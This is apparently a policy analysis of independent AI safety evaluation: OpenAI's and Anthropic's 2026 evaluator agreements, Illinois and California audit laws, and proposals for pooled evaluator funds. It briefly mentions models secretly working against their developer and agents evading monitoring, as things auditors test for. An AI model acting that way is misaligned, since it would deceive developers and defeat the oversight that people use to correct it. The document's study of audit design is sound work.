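On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares the announced terms. Transluce's terms come from its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's come from its announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News summarises in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR's and Goodfire's come mostly from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in the same article and ITPro quotes in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

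| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitoring to follow | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December | — | — |
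| Access | Selected models, including unreleased ones; code, training data and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and transcripts | Versions of the model saved during that run; transcripts and monitoring records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | — (Apollo normally charges market rates) | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None, under METR's own rules | — |
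| Staff interviews | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | None listed | — | — |
| Attestation | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say | None listed | — | — |
| Publication | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions | One report, on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | Findings as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

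Apollo's redaction clause is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the July–August pilot, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Supporters of agreements can fairly cite this as evidence that terms get better with practice.

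OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad. Apollo will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, since it can't inspect material it hasn't received.

The attestation clause applies to what Apollo learns in conversation. For example, an engineer might say that OpenAI's monitoring was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the records or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. An argument for the clause is that employees can be wrong and a careless remark could reveal a secret. But the clause gives OpenAI the most control when the records are poor, which is when an employee's word may matter most.

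A more basic limitation of Transluce's agreement is that Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. The main argument for embedding assessors is that they can examine the risks of internal use, so the public will see the part of Transluce's work that least needed an embedded team. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can also hear Transluce's complaints. The agreement lets OpenAI redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", a much wider category than the AI Evaluator Forum's list. Transluce can at least disclose what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

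The timing is also awkward, because Transluce may be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI for further access. Six weeks from early December end in mid-January, and the two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce takes no payment, so the conflict comes from its need for access and not from money. None of the terms it lists would protect it from losing the follow-up assessment over a harsh report.

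METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement in which the company concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than what METR proposed in October.

Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an independent assessment. Its main purpose is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. According to Bak-Coleman, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, it partly owns a company working inside its closest competitor. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid the work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic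 controls Goodfire, and the work may make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should treat Goodfire's published findings as a supplier's.

### Was this employee-like access?

Transluce says that the access it has under its own agreement is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce had just signed the agreement and had every reason to describe it favourably, so this admission is better evidence than any critic's reading.

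Critics made similar complaints about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None had access to OpenAI's Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked.

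The restriction on interviews seems more damaging than the lack of Slack access. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news would have to let OpenAI know they were reporting it. This is close to the opposite of the "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff" that the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories had asked for.

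OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can follow a process to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. All of this could be true and Altman's promise still be unmet. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start small, but Altman knew in September that there were none. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for bringing in credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. He also notes that it linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord and not to Altman's pledge, which looks to him like a retreat.

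OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was walking back its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", and said embedded auditing fails if auditors are "hired to do a specific job".

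Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, and the OpenAI statement it quotes defends the programme without addressing them. Its coverage therefore doesn't show that OpenAI fired the three over embedded evaluation. Korbak knew first-hand how OpenAI dealt with outside evaluators, but he had also just lost his job there. Transluce's published terms support his main point about access, so that point doesn't depend on his word.

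### What Anthropic has agreed

Anthropic moved faster on its pledge, but with a partner that has more commercial ties. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, it announced the partnership with Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", including watching models in training and speaking directly to staff. The work covers tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, about 15 times what METR received in 2024.

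Anthropic's agreement with Accenture goes further on access than anything OpenAI agreed to in November. But Anthropic said many details were still open and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Altman also promised access comparable to an employee's, but the detailed terms turned out to be much narrower. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive. Anthropic planned to name more evaluators, and Accenture planned to do similar work for other developers.

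The AI Evaluator Forum's letter appeared on the same day. Accenture's contract to promote Anthropic's tools, on top of its fee for the evaluations, is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition about other significant business. DeAngelo's argument about large auditors gives some reason to trust Accenture, since a consultancy of its size could lose far more from a scandal than it could earn from Anthropic. But Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales and displease its clients. Keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from the sales staff would help, though both would still answer to the same owner.

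For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR took no compensation beyond its usual model access and tokens, and that it described its access to internal data as "unprecedented". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work began well before Anthropic's pledge and was separate from it, so it shouldn't count as fulfilling that pledge.

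METR could publish its overall conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but not all of the evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up.

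That reason is plausible, and METR was free to tell readers that the redactions mattered. But the case is weak evidence of whether METR could have published something Anthropic disliked. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slower industry, and a finding of rapid progress could help the sale and support the call for a slowdown. A report that Anthropic disputed, published with the evidence left in, would be a better test.

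Anthropic was also discussing having METR take part in the embedded programme at METR's own expense, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That would remove the fee, but Anthropic would still control who comes in and what they see. It would not satisfy critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

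## Audits required by law

These agreements depend on the developer's willingness to sign. A law can instead require an audit and still let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Supporters of this approach think that letting the developer choose does little harm if the audit is mandatory and someone else checks the auditor's work. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have operated on roughly these terms since 2002.

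### How the law polices financial auditors

American law requires a listed company to publish accounts checked by an outside auditor, and the company pays for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), which kept companies paying for their own audits but changed the conditions under which they do so.

The Act made the audit committee, a group of directors who are not managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The executives who prepare the accounts therefore no longer choose the firm that audits those accounts.

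The Act also barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial software. An auditor that had designed a client's software would be checking its own work. It might also keep quiet about problems in the accounts to protect a software contract worth more than the audit. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for it.

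Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB writes auditing standards and inspects audit firms, every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers that record what the auditor tested, and question the audit team to determine whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

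The PCAOB reported that in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the figure was 20%, down from 26%. These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors pick many audits for being risky, and an opinion without enough evidence behind it can still be correct. But firms had known for two decades that their files might be inspected, so inspection clearly doesn't guarantee good work. It does show the public how often audits are poor, and nobody currently has that information about AI evaluators' work.

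### An inspector for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, adapts much of this system to AI. More than 40 other people contributed, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could expect more work if developers adopted the proposal. It recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

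The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can see how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor could conclude | What it could miss | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The tested system has no glaring failures | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden | Standard conflict disclosures |
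| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company followed its policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, income from several clients, disclosed terms |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception | Developer may not pay; an oversight body can inspect the audit |
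| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody had thought of | Several independently selected teams; probably government involvement |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first of its four levels as a minimum for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The other two are not yet feasible. An auditor working at the first level relies heavily on what the company's staff say, so even a completely independent auditor could pass on a false statement. At the second level, the auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests and check that the model it examined is the one customers use.

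The proposal's rules on shares are a compromise. A lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company under audit, but other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. People who recently left a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. Stricter rules might leave too few qualified people. The proposal acknowledges that a lead auditor could still lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. It suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, which research on financial audits has linked to better results.

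An auditor should also avoid depending too much on one client. In financial auditing, the threshold for concern is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. An evaluator with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. That is hard with so few leading developers, so *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that AI auditors may need a higher threshold.

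Under a principle borrowed from finance, an auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, meaning that it counts the refusal against the company. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, however, Apollo can only note what it didn't see. Adverse inferences would penalize companies for withholding evidence, but someone would have to decide which refusals were justified.

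*Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the developer, because banning fees that depend on an audit's outcome doesn't stop auditors from fearing the loss of future work or access. That deadline has arrived, and the laws that Illinois and California passed in the meantime let the developer pay.

Its eight recommended next steps also do not include a general legal duty to undergo audits. It relies on government purchasing rules and insurance to create demand for them. Those could work for a developer that wants government contracts, but others could still refuse to be audited.

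### Illinois requires the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had laws on the most advanced AI models, but neither state requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Advocates had pushed for audits in both states and failed (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

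The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results.

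The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and it has no equivalent of Sarbanes-Oxley's list of banned services. It is therefore unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while promoting its tools. A court might count a large commercial contract as a financial interest, or it might limit the phrase to shares and similar stakes, since the Act expressly permits the auditor's own fee.

The auditor reports whether the developer complied with the Act, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. The Act requires the developer to follow a framework that it writes itself, setting out how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which it would act. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore pass easily. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates recognised standards, but the developer has a lot of freedom in how it does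 so.

Two other provisions extend the audit beyond paperwork. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The section under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a conscientious auditor would have to compare the developer's public claims with the evidence. If a developer announced that its monitoring catches nearly all attempts by its agents to evade control, but its records showed that the monitoring missed many, the auditor would have grounds to report a violation even if the developer had followed every procedure in its framework.

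The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't mention interviews with staff. It protects employees who report dangers to the state (including the attorney general), to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to the outside auditor.

To protect secrets, the developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but PCAOB inspectors depend on an auditor's files. If Illinois later wanted someone to inspect these audits, the auditor might have little to show the inspector.

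The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but can choose what to redact if it explains why. The state automatically receives only the redacted copy. The report must include the lead auditor's signature, the names of the people involved and their conflicts of interest, so readers will learn more about the auditor than they do from most system cards.

The penalty for failing to have an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, so a developer could pay less for skipping its first audit than for a good one. Embarrassment would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine would. The Act sets no penalty for auditors who do the job badly, and it doesn't require any public body to license or inspect them.

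### California regulates the auditor

California, by contrast, passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are evaluators that have met public criteria. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

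The table compares these laws with Illinois's and with the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in the US Congress.

| Measure | Who selects | Who pays | How often | What independence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Developer | Developer may pay | Yearly from 2028 | No financial interest either way; no outcome-contingent fee |
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Whoever wants an assessment | Assessed company may pay market rates | No duty to have one | No operational or management dependence; freedom from the company's control over conclusions; no outcome-contingent fee |
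| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Whoever wants an audit | — | No duty to have one | No job talks during the audit; no interest likely to impair judgment |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | — | — | Every six months | Licence through the Department of Commerce |

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity. Each IVO will also report yearly on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence. This is stricter oversight of auditors than the Illinois law provides, but the agency doesn't have to check audits by examining an IVO's files, as a PCAOB inspector would.

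SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though not conclusive proof. That could encourage audits, but a developer preparing for court would want an independent verification organisation (IVO) likely to approve of its work.

From 2029, AB 1405 will go further by requiring anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit in California to register and by letting the public report misconduct. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill's limits on auditors' employment weakened as it advanced. Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed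 them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company only while they take part in the audit, so they could apply days after finishing the report. A general ban on interests that would impair independence might exclude some former employees, but its scope is more open to dispute than a 12-month rule.

### Proposals that combine the two

The FRONTIER AI Act would combine compulsory assessments with public licensing, which neither state has done. Very large developers would have to show IVOs every six months that they were mitigating catastrophic risks, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop evaluation standards. Kalkar and colleagues list the bill as introduced in July 2026 and still not enacted in October. If it passes, developers may be able to satisfy the Illinois law by complying with the federal one,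 provided that Illinois has designated it and its audit requirements are at least as strict.

At leading developers' current pace, a yearly audit would cover about six releases and a six-monthly audit about three. Even six-monthly audits would be too infrequent to check every model before its release, so developers would still need the quicker tests that evaluators do now.

A second federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also require audits twice a year, by IVOs licensed by CAISI. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. This protection could help an evaluator publish a harsh report without fear that the developer would sue. It would also protect a careless evaluator from lawsuits by people who had relied on its report, which would remove one of the pressures that keep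 auditors honest.

Other states have done less. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five IVOs, Virginia has ordered a study, and Ohio is considering a voluntary licence.

### Promises without a penalty

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The developer appoints the evaluator, and can go without one if the model is similar to another that it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply quite often because there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world, though the developer would have to show that its search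 was genuine.

The White House accord is weaker still because it is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would break no law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). By signing, the companies publicly accepted outside auditors, which makes it harder for them to argue that an audit law would be unworkable.

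### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced an audit law for hiring software since July 2023, though no state has yet enforced one for advanced AI models. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Under terms much like Illinois's, the employer can choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor must not have helped to make, sell or use the tool, work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

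The city tells auditors exactly what to calculate. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish this figure but can keep using the tool, because the law sets no pass mark.

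In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. Most of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so outsiders couldn't tell an employer that was ignoring the law from one that was exempt.

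The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools were sent to the wrong place.

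Illinois will probably avoid the first of these problems. Its law applies to a few large companies, defined by their revenue and computing power, and the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements. If one of them fails to publish an audit, journalists and competitors will notice. The second problem is harder to avoid. In New York, it took a second set of reviewers to show how much the first had missed, and Illinois has not assigned anyone to review its auditors' work.

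### Would a mandate produce box-ticking?

Opponents of these laws argue that the state shouldn't require or register audits before anyone has agreed what a good one is. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a California hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards. She warned that a register without them would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but supporters of auditing share the concern. Kalkar and colleagues think badly designed mandates invite capture by the industry, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of a "checkbox exercise".

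The Illinois law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted criteria exist for auditing advanced AI. Each auditor will have to choose its own, and each developer can then choose the auditor whose criteria suit it. An earlier version of California's SB 813 could have reduced this problem. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have created a commission to write standards for the audits themselves, one set for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The enacted law mainly directs the agency to write criteria for auditors.

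But standards alone don't prevent box-ticking. New York's standard is precise enough for two auditors with the same data to get the same impact ratio, but an auditor can calculate it correctly without checking whether the tool picks good candidates or treats disabled applicants fairly. So *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standardising the steps of an audit and what counts as sufficient evidence, while letting auditors choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

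Supporters of a mandate reply that waiting for standards could mean waiting indefinitely, because auditors work out standards by doing audits, and developers have little reason to pay for audits nobody requires. The history of financial auditing supports this argument. Congress required listed companies to publish audited accounts in the 1930s, and the American profession adopted its first general auditing standards in the 1940s. Illinois also allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, which is enough time to write at least basic criteria.

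The same history gives less support for also delaying the inspection of auditors. Nearly 70 years passed between the first federal audit requirements and the creation of the PCAOB, and Congress acted only after Andersen had approved Enron's accounts. Illinois could act sooner, since it will already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law. The legislature would have to give the state agency the power to inspect auditors, and the agency would have to find inspectors who understand AI and don't hope to work for the companies involved. Until then, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent checks on the quality of audits and publish the results.

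## Taking choice and payment away from developers

OpenAI's agreements protect some of an evaluator's conclusions, and Illinois will make audits compulsory, but in both cases the developer chooses the evaluator and decides whether to hire it again. Supporters of a stricter approach think no contract or inspection can make up for this. They want someone other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluator.

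The best argument for not letting developers choose their evaluators applies even if every evaluator is honest. Five equally skilled evaluators might draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk in different places, so that, given the same models, they would fail 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of them. With random assignment, 30% of models would fail on average. If developers could choose and knew the evaluators' records, they would all hire the most lenient one, and only 10% would fail.

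Evaluator shopping is choosing the evaluator most likely to be favourable. A contract can't prevent it, because it governs only how the chosen evaluator works and has no effect on which evaluators the developer passes over. An inspector who read a lenient evaluator's files would find careful work that supports its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another.

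A contract protects an evaluator only until it expires. A three-year appointment that the developer can't cancel would remove the fear of dismissal in the first year, but by the third year the evaluator will be thinking about renewal, unless the contract prohibits it.

Supporters usually want developers neither to choose nor to pay their evaluators, but removing choice is probably more important. METR takes no fee but still depends on developers for access. An evaluator assigned by a public body could charge the developer and still gain little from a lenient report, if the fee was fixed and the developer bought nothing else from it.

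### From levy to report

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for such a system. Under it, a law would require developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee would depend on the expected work, given factors such as how many model families a developer has, how much they change and how complex they are to assess.

Two bodies would run the system. A designation and oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify for which kinds of work and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. The administrator would be part of the designation body but have its own governance, which would exclude developers and evaluators.

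Suppose the law requires a developer to have its new model evaluated for hacking risk. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they will need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects bids with inadequate expertise or security, then compares the prices of the rest. The developer can object to the committee's choice if it documents a conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications, but it can't ask for someone else.

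If the developer then refuses to hand over records, it has to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. The administrator pays in stages, such as when the evaluator finishes collecting data and submits the final assessment. Before each payment, it checks that certified people did the work and followed the plan. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings, so it would have difficulty rewarding evaluators for convenient ones.

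The developer and the designation body receive the full report, as do regulators and courts where necessary. The public gets a shorter statement of the result, its scope and its limits. This is a weakness of the plan, because the public would have to trust that the designation body had read the full report properly. Illinois, by contrast, will make developers publish the audit report itself, with redactions.

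A protected reserve within the fund would pay for replications, incident investigations and retests after a developer fixes a problem. Set rules would determine when this money is released, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. If a developer disputes a finding, the reserve would pay a panel of other evaluators to examine it. Evaluators have a reason to be careful if they know that someone may repeat their work, but how strong a reason depends on how often work is repeated. Kalkar and colleagues don't propose a replication rate or a size for the reserve.

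### A voluntary fund and an oversight board

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler fund in 2025. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Money is not the main obstacle, since even the lowest contribution would buy about ten audits at $1 million each, the starting price that *Frontier AI Auditing* gives for its second level of assurance.

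The main obstacle is getting developers to keep paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. This could happen much sooner than passing a law, but a developer that disliked its assessors could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie also want penalties for companies that retaliate against assessors, which would be hard to impose through a voluntary fund.

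Their model is the German inspection body TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The example shows that companies can pool inspection before the law requires it. But an association that insures boilers has its own reason to be strict, because it loses money when it misses a fault. An AI fund that only paid for assessments would lose nothing when an assessor missed a danger.

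Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, say less about collecting money and more about supervising auditors. They think a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay. They also propose an audit oversight board, inside or outside a public agency, that would set the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who broke the rules. The board could forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. Unlike Kalkar and colleagues, they leave open whether a law, a regulator or the industry should put this in place.

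Raji and colleagues also surveyed audit schemes in other industries, and their results show that a pooled fund would be unusual. Ten of the schemes used outside examiners. In six of these, including those for organic food and children's products, the audited company chose and paid a private auditor. In the other four, including nursing home inspections, a public agency did the audits. None had a public body choosing and paying private auditors, though a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, used a similar arrangement and produced more accurate reports.

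### What the precedents show

Kalkar and colleagues borrow parts of their design from existing bodies. The table shows who pays and who chooses in five of them.

| Precedent | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Listed companies and broker-dealers, through compulsory fees | The PCAOB chooses its inspectors; each company still chooses its auditor |
| Drug review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Drug companies, through user fees since 1992 | The FDA |
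| "Skilled person" reviews for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The firm under review | The FCA or the firm |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry | Research and review committees that are independent of the sponsors |
| Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on user content | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | A legal entity separate from Meta holds the members' contracts |

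The PCAOB's fees show that a government can make companies pay for supervision they didn't ask for, since companies that don't pay face legal action. But the fees pay for inspecting auditors, not for the audits, and a company's audit committee still hires its auditor. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for the levy but not for assigning evaluators.

Drug review is a closer comparison, because a company pays for the examination of its product and can't choose who does it. But it is hard to copy, partly because drug companies run the clinical trials and the FDA reviews the results, while AI evaluators are supposed to run their own tests. A drug also generally can't go on sale until the FDA approves it, which gives the company a strong reason to cooperate. The industry has a say in the fees too, because Congress has to renew them every five years and the FDA first negotiates the terms with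 drug companies.

A skilled-person review is an investigation of a financial firm by an independent expert. The FCA can appoint the expert itself and make the firm pay. It orders these reviews when it has a reason to look into a particular firm, so similar reviews would be better suited to investigating AI incidents than to routine testing. OpenAI chose its own outside investigators after the attack on Hugging Face, but a regulator with the FCA's power could have chosen them and made OpenAI pay.

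The Health Effects Institute takes industry money but keeps its sponsors out of the review of its research. Its task is easier than an AI evaluator's, however, because it studies how pollution affects health rather than whether one manufacturer's car is safe. A single report is therefore less likely to block any one sponsor's product launch.

Meta started the Oversight Board's trust with $130 million for six years, or about $22 million a year. Trustees must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract, so Meta can't dismiss a critic on its own. An AI developer could set up a similar trust without waiting for a law, and this would protect evaluators better than an annual contract does. But the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust, so the arrangement mostly postpones the board's dependence until the money runs low.

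### Governments as evaluators

A government can also do the testing itself and pay for it from taxes. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, is about who should create the tests, but much of its reasoning also applies to running them. Public institutes can use classified information and don't depend on developers for business, which matters most for dangers such as biological weapons. But government testing is expensive and slow, and if the state does all of it, other evaluators have little chance to develop.

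British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package included a separate biosecurity programme, for which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. None of the credits go to the institute, but the government that runs it is accepting help from two companies whose models the institute tests, and that help could be worth more than the institute's new funding.

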